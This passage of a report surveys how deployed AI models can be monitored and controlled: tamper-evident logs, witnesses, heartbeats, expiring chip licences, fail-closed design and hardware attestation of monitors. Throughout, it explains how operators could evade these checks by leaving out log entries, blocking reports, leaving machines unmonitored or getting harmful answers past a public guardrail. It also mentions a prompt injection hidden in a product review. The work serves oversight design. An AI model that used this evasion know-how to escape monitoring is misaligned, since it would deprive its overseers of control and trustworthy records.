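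Michael was wrong about Claude Gov, but his argument is a reasonable objection to other designs. Providers of hosted models enforce their rules by refusing requests, and no army wants a supplier that might refuse one during a battle. Soldiers would care little whether the provider had refused on principle or because its classifier had raised a false alarm. A monitor that only records and reports would avoid this problem, but it would send evidence of military operations to a private company.

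In this dispute, the supplier's degree of technical control doesn't explain which company the Department excluded. If that control were the concern, OpenAI should worry the Department more than Anthropic, because OpenAI runs live software that it can change. But the Department signed with OpenAI. In the California case, the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

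The California court set aside one designation on August 27, 2026, but on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different statute. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The Washington court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Giving up all access after delivery therefore did not protect the company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could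 now treat ordinary commercial powers, such as cutting off a customer who hasn't paid, as risks. If that is right, a provider that offered the US military a monitor able to suspend service would give the government a legal ground for excluding the provider.

### Proprietary models on customers' machines

Companies also want to run proprietary models on their own hardware, usually to keep their data in-house. The provider's main worry is then that the customer will copy the weights. NVIDIA has published a design in which the model runs inside a trusted execution environment. A separate service releases the keys needed to use the model only if an attestation shows that the machine has loaded approved software.

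NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains that, in this design, the model provider decides which telemetry events the software emits, and the platform operator decides whether to collect them. If the provider's software never emits an event when someone uses a particular tool, the operator has nothing to collect, and any event the software does emit is lost if the operator has switched off collection. Logging of prompts and answers is off by default.

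This design suits an operator and a provider who each have something to protect. The operator can keep the service running with reports on its health, speed and errors, without seeing the weights, and the provider doesn't need the customer's prompts. But the design assumes both can be trusted. An operator that misuses the model can choose not to collect the events that would show the misuse, and the provider can't overrule that choice.

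The provider has more protection for the software itself. Each attestation and key-release decision produces a log entry with the time, the software's hash, the version of the policy applied and the reason for any failure. In an emergency the operator can restart, move or delete the running software, but this doesn't let it read the keys. If the emergency work changes any component that the attestation measures, the service withholds production keys until someone reviews, approves and registers the new version.

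A provider could extend this to monitoring by including a reporting program among the measured components. An operator that removed the program would then lose the keys, much as a customer that refuses retention loses access to a hosted model. The check would show that the program was present when the model started, but not that anyone received its reports. On an isolated network, the service that releases the keys would also have to be inside the network, where the provider may have no control over it.

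### Openly released weights

None of this works once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Weights can't send reports, so any reporting has to be done by the separate program that loads and runs them. If vLLM's developers removed the setting that turns off its usage reports, a user could still delete the code that sends them, because the source is public. Bundling the weights with a closed-source program that always sends reports wouldn't help either, because anyone who can read the weights and knows the model's architecture can write another program to run them.

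A developer might instead train the model to answer only when it detects a monitor, but anyone who holds the weights can fake the monitor's signal or train the model further until it answers without one. Encrypting the weights, as in NVIDIA's design, would restore some control, but then the developer has not really released them. The developer also can't recall released copies, so if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but operators can keep using the old one.

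A licence can still require operators to report, and a large company with a legal department may well comply. But the developer has to identify violators before it can sue them, and people can download weights anonymously and pass them on. Enforceable monitoring of open models therefore has to rely on something other than the model and its software.

One option is a chip with its own protected reporting function, which could keep sending reports no matter which program its owner ran, though the reports might not identify the model. A scheme aimed at data-centre chips would also miss small models running on ordinary personal computers.

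Hosting companies can see more. A company that serves an open model from its own servers handles the prompts and answers, as Anthropic does with Claude, and could impose the same conditions. A company that only rents out machines may not know which model is on them, and comparing file hashes with those of known models would catch only exact copies. Because the weights are public, a customer who dislikes one host's conditions can take the same model to another host or run it on their own hardware. A host's conditions can bind such a customer only if its competitors impose similar ones and the customer can't easily buy suitable hardware.

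The law can require operators to keep logs and show them to inspectors, whatever software they use. This is likely to have some effect on a hospital or bank that runs an open model, because it has an address, a regulator and much to lose. A criminal group running the same model on rented machines under a false name will ignore the requirement. To enforce it, the authorities would first have to find the group through the hosting company, the hardware or the harm it causes.

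## Keeping records complete, and what happens when reports stop

A hospital that has to keep logs of its AI system usually keeps them on its own machines, where administrators can edit any file and may rewrite damaging entries before an inspector asks for the logs. Cryptographers were working on this problem in the 1990s, and their methods make such rewriting easy to detect. The methods help much less when the operator never writes an entry or when reports stop.

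### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. If Dᵢ is the i-th record, the logging program computes

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ)

from an agreed starting value Y₀. The latest value therefore depends on every earlier record and on their order.

A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. Suppose the operator logs how many requests its AI system handles each hour. Each new hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (new record), starting from a hash of 0.

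| Hour | Requests | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 × 33 + 8 = 239 | 39 |

The operator sends the last value, 39, to the recipient. If the operator later changes the second record from 45 to 5, the chain values become 12, 89, 53 and 79, and the last no longer matches the recipient's 39. With this toy function, it could repair the chain by also changing the third record from 30 to 10, which brings the third value back to 33. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a repair.

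The protection works only if the recipient already holds a value. An operator that has sent nothing can change the 45, recompute the chain and present 79 as the original result. It can also rewrite anything it has logged since its last report.

### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the entries written between reports. In their design, an untrusted machine writes the log and contacts a trusted machine only occasionally. The two begin by sharing a secret key, A₀. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

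1. It encrypts the record with a key derived from the current secret, Aᵢ, and extends the hash chain over the encrypted record to get Yᵢ.
2. It computes a tag Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, does much the same job as a signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks the tag.
3. It computes the next secret, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and permanently erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ but can't work out A₅₀₀ or any earlier key, because nobody can run a sound hash function backwards. The intruder therefore can't read the old entries or forge replacements. The intruder can delete entries 400 to 500, but the trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and will detect the loss when the two machines next communicate.

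The encryption key also depends on the type of entry, so the trusted machine can give an outside auditor the keys to incident records, for example, without giving them the keys to prompts.

Schneier and Kelsey note that once intruders control the machine, they can write whatever they like in new entries, and that cryptography can't stop them from deleting entries. It can reveal a deletion, but only once the machine makes contact. If a fast, reliable connection is always available, the machine should send each entry away as it writes it. Otherwise the designer has to choose how often the machine reports, based on how often intruders are likely to succeed.

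Kelsey later added, in a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that worries about hackers, but not for an operator under suspicion, which controls the machine from the first entry and could keep copies of the keys it was supposed to erase. With such an operator, the keys have to be kept in hardware it can't read.

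Another drawback of shared keys is that the recipient could forge entries too. An operator accused because of entries in its own log could claim that the recipient had forged them. Jason Holt later adapted the idea to digital signatures, which avoid this problem.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's latest chain values. Anyone rewriting one log would then have to rewrite the others too. This offers little protection among servers owned by one operator, but it could work between companies that have no reason to cover for each other.

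### Hash trees and short proofs

Hash chains are slow to check, because confirming that a chain contains an entry means working through it from that entry to the latest value. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one particular event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design arranges the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it, and needed about 3 kilobytes.

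Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that vouch for websites' identities, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, illustrate it with a log of seven records:

```
            root
          /      \
        k          l
       / \        / \
      g   h      i   j
     / \ / \    / \
    a  b c  d  e   f
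```

Here a to f and j are the hashes of the seven records, g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), and so on up to the root, H(k, l). The operator signs the root and sends it to the recipient.

Suppose the recipient later wants an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the log, for the fourth record. The operator supplies the record and the hashes c, g and l. The recipient hashes the record to get d, then computes h = H(c, d), k = H(g, h) and H(k, l). If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the log and nobody has altered it.

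Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above its entries, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A consistency proof shows that records have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. When the example log held four records, its root was k. A recipient who kept k needs only l to compute H(k, l) and compare it with the new root. A match shows that the first four records are unchanged. For a log of n entries, a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 hashes (672 bytes) for the million-entry log.

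Crosby and Wallach also show how to delete old events from a log under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. That would help an operator whose contracts or legal retention periods require it to delete records as well as keep them.

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and point out that an operator that knows nobody will check an entry can tamper with it without being caught.

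### Witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for its customers. Each log would pass every consistency check, because each would only grow. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted party.

Witnesses reduce that dependence. A witness is an outside party that keeps track of the latest signed root it has seen from a log. When the log produces a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same log.

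Suppose recipients accept a root only if at least N of M witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of N witnesses share at least 2N − M members, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting roots. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, the overlap is at least five, so an operator would need at least five corrupt witnesses to show two different logs.

Transparency.dev described a network of 15 purpose-built witness devices run by trusted custodians. All 15 came from one team at Google, however, and Transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to run their own. Witnesses for a treaty between states would need to be more independent still, since the parties might not trust any company based in a rival's territory.

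Logs of this kind are already in everyday use. The programming language Go has a public log of software module hashes, and its installation tool checks an inclusion proof for every module it downloads. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that an attacker who releases a malicious module can't hide its log entry.

Witnesses need to see only hashes, so an AI operator could use them without revealing any prompts, but they can't tell whether the records are true. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda keeps the original data in a separate database and puts only hashes in the log. An AI operator that did the same could delete prompts when their retention period ended without changing the log. Valsorda warns that the database must save the original before its hash enters the log. If the original is missing later, nobody can tell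 whether it was lost by accident or the operator is refusing to produce it.

### Events that never enter the log

If an AI agent takes 1,000 actions and its software logs only 990, the chain will still be unbroken, every proof will verify, and all the witnesses will sign. The log shows that nobody has changed or removed its entries, but not that ten actions were never logged. Designers can narrow this gap in several ways, each of which requires something the operator doesn't control.

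Sequence numbers can reveal missing records if they are assigned before the operator can leave any out. Suppose the server running the model assigns each request a number on arrival, and the log contains every number except 6,211. The recipient can tell that one request is missing, but not what it was. If the operator's logging program assigns the numbers instead, it can drop the request first and number the rest without a gap. Sequence numbers alone don't reveal records missing from the end of the log, so the server should also regularly report the latest number it has assigned.

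A hardware counter gives the recipient a total to compare with the log. For example, a chip might have a counter in protected memory that can only go up. If the counter shows 160 hours of use in a week and the log accounts for 80, the operator needs to explain the difference. The counter doesn't show what the chip was doing in the unlogged hours.

Records that other people keep for their own purposes are often better evidence. A cloud company has bills, an electricity supplier has meter readings, and an email provider has a record of any emails an agent sends through it.

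The recipient only needs to compare a sample. If an operator leaves out 2% of its agents' emails at random, and the recipient checks 150 emails chosen from the provider's records, the chance of finding at least one omission is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But this check won't catch an operator that leaves out only actions with no outside trace.

Certificate Transparency has a cleverer solution, in which web browsers are meant to reject any certificate that comes without proof of submission to a log. Companies that issue certificates then have a strong reason to log them all, because an unlogged certificate would be useless. Similarly, a bank's payment system could refuse instructions from an AI agent unless they came with an inclusion proof. This works only for actions that someone outside the operator's control has to accept, so it wouldn't cover a company that uses a model to analyse its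 own files.

### Records of agents' actions

A log of prompts and answers is a poor record of an AI agent's work, because an investigator also needs to know what the agent did and who allowed it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a format called the action evidence package. Each record has an identifier for the action, the inputs and tool calls, the outcome, and the source of authorisation, which may be a human approver, a credential delegated to the agent, or an automated policy check. The agent's software signs the records and chains them together.

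If an agent deletes a table from a customer database, a reviewer could use the record to classify the deletion as authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to decide, indeterminate. A plain log of the database command would show the deletion but not whether anyone had approved it.

All of this still comes from software that the operator runs. Sokolov compares it to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, rather than a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. If the operator has secretly replaced the model or disabled a safety filter, the records can have valid signatures and still be misleading. Sokolov therefore proposes tying each record to a hardware attestation, and has tried this on an emulated security chip with made-up records.

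Re-running the model is usually not a substitute. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, and even with the same settings, small differences in how chips round numbers can change the output. A reviewer who repeats the recorded input and gets a different answer has not shown that the record is false.

The format doesn't solve the completeness problem either, because an action without a record has no identifier to look up. The recipient could count an agent's tool calls at a single gateway if the agent had no other route to its tools and the operator couldn't change the count.

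### Heartbeats and buffers

Valsorda's server publishes a newly signed root every 24 hours, even if the log has no new entries, so it in effect sends a daily heartbeat.

A heartbeat needs proof that it is recent, or the operator could replay an old one. The recipient can send a random number for the device to include in its signed reply, or rely on outside timestamps. In Valsorda's design, witnesses date their signatures, so a reader can tell if the server has supplied an old version of the log.

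Including the latest chain value and the number of entries so far in each heartbeat also helps, because the operator then can't rewrite anything it logged earlier without contradicting the heartbeat. A daily heartbeat leaves at most a day's entries open to rewriting. But a heartbeat shows only that the reporting component was working. A device can report accurately on one program while another runs unobserved, unless the component can observe both.

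Connections can fail for innocent reasons, so a well-designed device buffers its reports, storing them locally until it can send them. If the device produces 100 one-kilobyte records a second, a three-day outage requires about 26 gigabytes of storage, which is cheap. When the storage is full, the device has to overwrite old records, discard new ones or stop work, and the recipient should know in advance which it will do.

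Buffering also helps the recipient interpret a silence once it ends. After a genuine outage, the whole backlog should arrive with its sequence numbers and chain intact. If the heartbeats resume but the backlog never arrives, the connection alone cannot explain the missing records, though the operator may have lost them in a real failure. The operator held the records during the outage, so their value depends on the erased keys or on protected hardware.

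Schneier and Kelsey deal with a similar excuse. When their logging machine starts a new log, it contacts the trusted machine and waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, it writes an entry giving the reason and closes the log. An intruder therefore can't delete a whole log and then claim it never started. They let the designer decide whether the machine may do other work while it waits, but suggest that it might not in high-security uses.

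### How many missed reports are innocent

Suppose 100,000 devices each report once a day, and each report has a 0.1% chance of being missed for an innocent reason, such as a restart. The recipient should expect 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day. Investigating them all would take a large staff, and investigators who had found nothing wrong in thousands of cases would probably stop looking very hard.

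The recipient could instead wait until a device has missed three reports in a row. If misses are independent, the chance that a device misses three particular reports by accident is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Across the fleet, that gives 0.0001 false alarms a day, or about one every 27 years. Waiting for two misses in a row would give about one every ten days.

The drawback is a three-day gap in detection. If an operator disconnects a device after its Sunday report, the recipient gets no alarm until Wednesday's report fails to arrive. This delay may not matter for tracking where chips are, but it matters a great deal if an AI agent could do serious damage in an afternoon.

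The rule also needs a limit on total misses, since a device that reports only every third day would otherwise never trigger it. If each device has an independent 0.1% chance of innocently missing a report each day, a limit of three misses a year would wrongly flag only about 55 of the 100,000 devices.

Misses are not independent, because a device that has lost its connection today is quite likely to be without it tomorrow. Suppose that after one miss, the chance of another the next day is 50% instead of 0.1%. The chance of missing three particular reports in a row is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025%. On any given day, about 25 devices would have missed the last three reports for innocent reasons, 250,000 times as many as if misses were independent.

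Outages also affect many devices at once. If one cable serves a data centre with 5,000 devices and repairs take a week, all 5,000 will trigger the alarm on the third day. A fault in the recipient's own server could make the entire fleet appear silent. The recipient can group alarms by site and treat each outage as one event, but it then needs evidence from someone other than the operator that the outage was real. Otherwise, an operator that wanted to hide a whole data centre could report a broken cable.

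These numbers make it hard for a Verifier to presume a silent party guilty, an idea Baker and colleagues take from nuclear practice. The presumption is fair only if innocent silences are rare or the operator can account for them another way, such as by admitting an inspector.

### Permissions that expire

With a heartbeat, the recipient has to act when reports stop. An expiring permission reverses this, so the system stops unless the recipient renews the permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that this suits AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A chip that needs regular renewal will stop in those conditions because no renewal reaches it.

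Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had already worked out a version that might need only new firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A regulator would issue licences in the form of small signed files. Each one names a particular chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The scheme works as follows:

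1. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it does no computing and asks for one.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

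Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days. Chips could store several licences to avoid interruptions, and owners of chips on isolated networks could request new ones by email. But an owner with a large stock of licences could keep running their chips long after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie therefore suggests that the regulator require evidence that the chip has used its old licences before granting more.

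A regulator could make licence renewal depend on reports. To get next week's licence, an operator would first have to submit this week's records, with no gaps in the numbering. If it stopped reporting, its licence would automatically lapse, so the licence's length would limit how long a chip could run without reporting. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which has both advantages and drawbacks for governance. An eight-day licence that the operator can renew only in its last two days allows for a two-day outage at most. A longer licence is easier on honest operators, but it also lets dishonest ones run chips for longer without reporting.

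The firmware version relies on the chip to protect its memory and meter from the owner, and Petrie concedes that it would be vulnerable to physical attacks. The later design would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each would control some essential part of the chip's work and keep its own allowance, which would start at zero whenever the chip was switched on. Ten thousand circuits of about 40,000 transistors each would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to bypass most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. The design requires new chips, so it would not cover chips already sold.

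Both designs are proposals, although chips that need a licence for some functions are already on sale. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock certain features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the idea furthest. It proposes allowances measured in computing operations, so that very large training runs would need new approval partway through, and describes the result as a pause button for governments or international bodies.

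In the United States, Representative Bill Foster has pursued a related idea since 2025. He wanted chips to stop booting if they lacked an export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Infobae reported in November 2026 that Foster would introduce a bill in 2027 to require operating licences for advanced chips, with each chip checking its licence before it connects. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would only reveal where chips are, not disable them. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

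### Keep running or stop

A system fails open if it keeps running when its monitoring breaks down, and fails closed if it stops. Systems with ordinary telemetry fail open. A chip that stops working when its licence expires fails closed, as does a hosted service that refuses requests it can't log.

Failing closed at the first missed report would be unworkable for large jobs. Training a model can require 10,000 chips to work together for weeks. If each chip had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day and one alarm stopped the job, the chance of the job running for a day without stopping would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about tamper alarms, which could interfere with training in a large cluster even if they were rare on any one chip.

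Whether to stop a device that misses a report depends on how likely the miss is to be deliberate and on the harm at stake. Suppose one operator a month in the fleet of 100,000 devices switches off a device's reports to hide something. There will also be about 3,000 innocent misses a month, so stopping every device at its first miss is worthwhile only if one concealed misuse does more than 3,000 times as much harm as one needless stop. Misuse might be that harmful for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but almost certainly not for a hospital's diagnostic system. The better choice for the hospital is to keep the system running, buffer its records and investigate.

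Failing closed also lets anyone who can interrupt the reports stop the service. A criminal could do this to one company by cutting its connection, and a fault at the recipient could stop everyone's service. Petrie considers the extreme case, in which someone destroys every copy of the keys that sign licences and permanently disables the chips. The remedies are backups in several places and licences that last for days, leaving time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a physical storage device. If the system fails open instead, anyone who interrupts the reports can use it unmonitored.

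There are compromises between shutting a system down immediately and letting it run as normal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity. An AI agent that had lost contact with its monitor could finish reading a document but not send money or run code on other machines. A training job could save its progress before stopping, so that a false alarm would waste hours of work instead of weeks.

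Between states, it matters a great deal who can withhold permission. The US military already worries that a supplier can disable Claude, and it would worry far more if a foreign government could let the licences for its chips lapse during a war. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. If three states all had to sign, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each state could license itself and the scheme would restrain nobody. If two of the three had to sign, no state could license its own chips or shut down another's alone, but two allies could shut down the third's.

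## Proving that the monitoring software is running

Hash chains and expiring licences protect a log and its delivery, but neither shows which software wrote the log. A hospital that had agreed to run an audited diagnostic model with a monitoring program could run other software instead and sign false entries with the correct key. With attestation, the hardware reports which software the machine has loaded, so the log's recipient doesn't have to rely on the hospital's account.

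### Measured startup

To measure a program, in this context, is to hash it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, describe a device that measures its software in stages as it starts:

1. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and then starts it.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then starts it.
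3. The kernel can do the same for an application, such as a monitoring program.

Each stage hashes the next program before starting it, so an altered program cannot hide its own hash. An altered bootloader could give a false hash for the kernel, but the recipient would see from the bootloader's own hash that the bootloader had been altered, and would disregard every later hash.

The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each new component, the hardware computes

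R_new = H(R_old, H(component))

As in a log's hash chain, the final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

Intel and AMD server processors also offer confidential virtual machines, which are trusted execution environments large enough to hold an operating system and its programs. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory at launch. This hash covers only the starting state, but Linux can also hash files as the running machine opens them and add each hash to a protected register, which lets a recipient check programs that started later.

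### Challenge, report and verdict

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three roles. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, the verifier checks the report, and the relying party, usually the recipient in a monitoring scheme, decides how to act on the result. Their verifier may be only a checking service, whereas the Verifier in Baker and colleagues' treaty scheme is the party seeking to confirm compliance.

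To start a check, the verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that prevents replay, as in heartbeats. The hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements and returns them.

The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's root of trust, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values, which are the hashes of approved software. It passes its verdict to the relying party.

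Sokolov ran these checks on the emulated security chip. An unmodified system with a fresh nonce received the verdict "attested". Changing the measurement that stood for the model produced "contested", and replaying an old report produced "expired". Sokolov also presented a forged record of an agent's action alongside a genuine report. The check failed because the report's signature covered a hash of the true record. Including this hash in the signed report lets a recipient tie a log entry to the state of the machine that produced it.

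NVIDIA runs the verifier that Fleet Intelligence uses for its daily checks. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the verifier takes its reference values from a reference integrity manifest, a signed list of the values that genuine hardware and firmware should produce. A separate service shows whether NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate.

Even if the GPU passes attestation, the verifier can't tell from that alone whether a monitoring program is running, because the program would normally run on the server's main processor. The verifier also needs that processor's measurements. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, also considers it more secure to check both together, because the GPU's protection relies on the main processor to control the data passing between them.

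NVIDIA makes the GPU, vouches for its key, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier. Customers can run their own verifier, but they still have to trust NVIDIA for the other three. A bank may accept that, but a state that regards NVIDIA as subject to a rival government may not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips.

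### No monitor, no key

A failed check matters only if it has consequences. In NVIDIA's design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, a machine that fails is automatically denied the key that decrypts the model's weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for confidential virtual machines. A similar NVIDIA procedure covers containers, which are smaller software packages.

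To enforce monitoring in the same way, the provider would build and sign an image, a complete copy of the software that the virtual machine starts from, and include the monitor in it. It would then encrypt the weights and give the key to a key service, along with a policy for releasing it. The operator would receive the image and the encrypted weights. When the operator started the virtual machine, the following messages would pass:

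| Step | Message | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine asks the key service for the model's key | Someone wants to run the model |
| 2 | The verifier sends the machine a nonce | Only the number to include in the report |
| 3 | The machine sends the verifier signed measurements of its processor, GPU and image, with the nonce | The hardware and exact software in use, including the monitor, but no prompts or outputs |
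| 4 | The verifier sends the key service its verdict | Whether the machine satisfies the provider's policy |
| 5 | The key service sends the key into the machine's protected memory | The software inside gets the key; the operator learns only that the machine passed |

The machine then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests. If the operator had removed the monitor from the image, the measurements in step 3 would not match the reference values and the key service would withhold the key. The verifier also rejects machines with unexpected firmware or disabled security features.

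In step 5, the key must reach the same machine that passed the check. *RFC 9334* leaves such details to particular protocols. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes one solution, in which the signed report covers both the nonce and the machine's key for the encrypted connection.

The provider also depends on whoever runs the key service. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine version, the service is on the customer's premises, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. A provider that distrusts the customer would have to run the service itself, which may be impossible on an isolated network.

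### Two working prototypes

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a named guardrail ran for each response. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs and answers. The guardrail and the program around it are public, so anyone can compute their expected hash. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays secret. For each response, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed record of the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the input and output. Verification caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the response.

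*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before release. The system turns each user request into a list of permitted actions and applicable laws. If a user asks an agent to summarise product reviews and email the result, for example, the list permits fetching the reviews and sending the email. If a review contains hidden instructions to do something else, an attested monitor checks the resulting action against the list and blocks it. KNOX records every action and verdict, and several regulators can check the record independently without seeing the model's weights.

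### Whether the approved code is any good

Attestation identifies code but does not test whether it works correctly. If the approved monitor has a bug that makes it skip every tenth request, every machine running it will still pass attestation.

For example, the content-safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues used recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in a public collection of chat messages. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and design an agent to get harmful answers past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety. KNOX has a similar limit because it uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law, and the attestation shows only that the model ran, not whether its judgment was right.

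Someone therefore has to examine the code behind the reference value. This is easiest if the source is public and the build is reproducible, so that everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The recipient can then read the code, compile it and compute the hash. If the code is secret, the recipient has to trust the developer's description of the code behind the hash.

Imamura proposes a way to check source code without revealing it. One attested program compiles the code, and another runs automated audits on it. Each produces a signed statement that includes the source code's hash, so a recipient can link the audit results to the software on the machine. Imamura's prototype ran a standard security scanner on Python code. The method's main weakness is that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that the recipient specify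 the audits in advance. Automated audits also miss some faults. Publishing a monitor's source code is simpler, and the model can stay private.

### Other machines, later changes and blocked reports

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. An operator with 100 servers could run the monitor on 60 and leave the other 40 unmonitored. Key release would keep the provider's model off those 40, but the operator could still use them to run any model whose weights it already had. Baker and colleagues therefore require the Verifier to account for the use of every known data centre.

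A machine's state can also change immediately after a check, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so if a server runs for 90 days without restarting, the last check could be 90 days old. The trusted execution environment should stop the administrator from changing the software from outside during that time, but it helps less if the approved software itself accepts new code. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text prompts after the measurement, since these can't run as programs.

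The recipient can repeat the check at intervals. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which a protected timer restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results. They present it as a defence against malware that blocks updates, but a provider could use it much like an expiring permission, to shut down a machine whose operator had tampered with the monitor.

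Attestation doesn't guarantee that reports reach their recipient, since the operator can still cut the power or block the network. But the provider can write the monitor to stop the model when reports don't get through. For example, the monitor could require a signed receipt from the recipient for each batch of reports, and stop the model after 1,000 requests without one. Anyone who read the monitor's code and checked its hash would know that this rule was in force.

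A time limit is harder to enforce. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and can't rely on an outside clock, which the operator may control. A limit on the number of requests avoids this problem, much as Petrie's chip licences are measured in clock cycles instead of days.

### When the operator owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD exclude active hardware tampering from the threats they protect against, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud*. A complete fix would require new hardware, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

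Both papers instead propose ways to establish who has custody of the machine, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing its processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. This check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. Rezabek and colleagues link the attestation to a second security component, certified by the cloud company, to show that the machine is in a known data centre. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

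These methods work well for an operator that rents its machines. A bank that runs a model in a commercial cloud can't open the servers, and the cloud company has little reason to help it cheat. But an operator that owns its machines would be vouching for itself. The same problem arises if the cloud company is under suspicion, or is based in a state that is.

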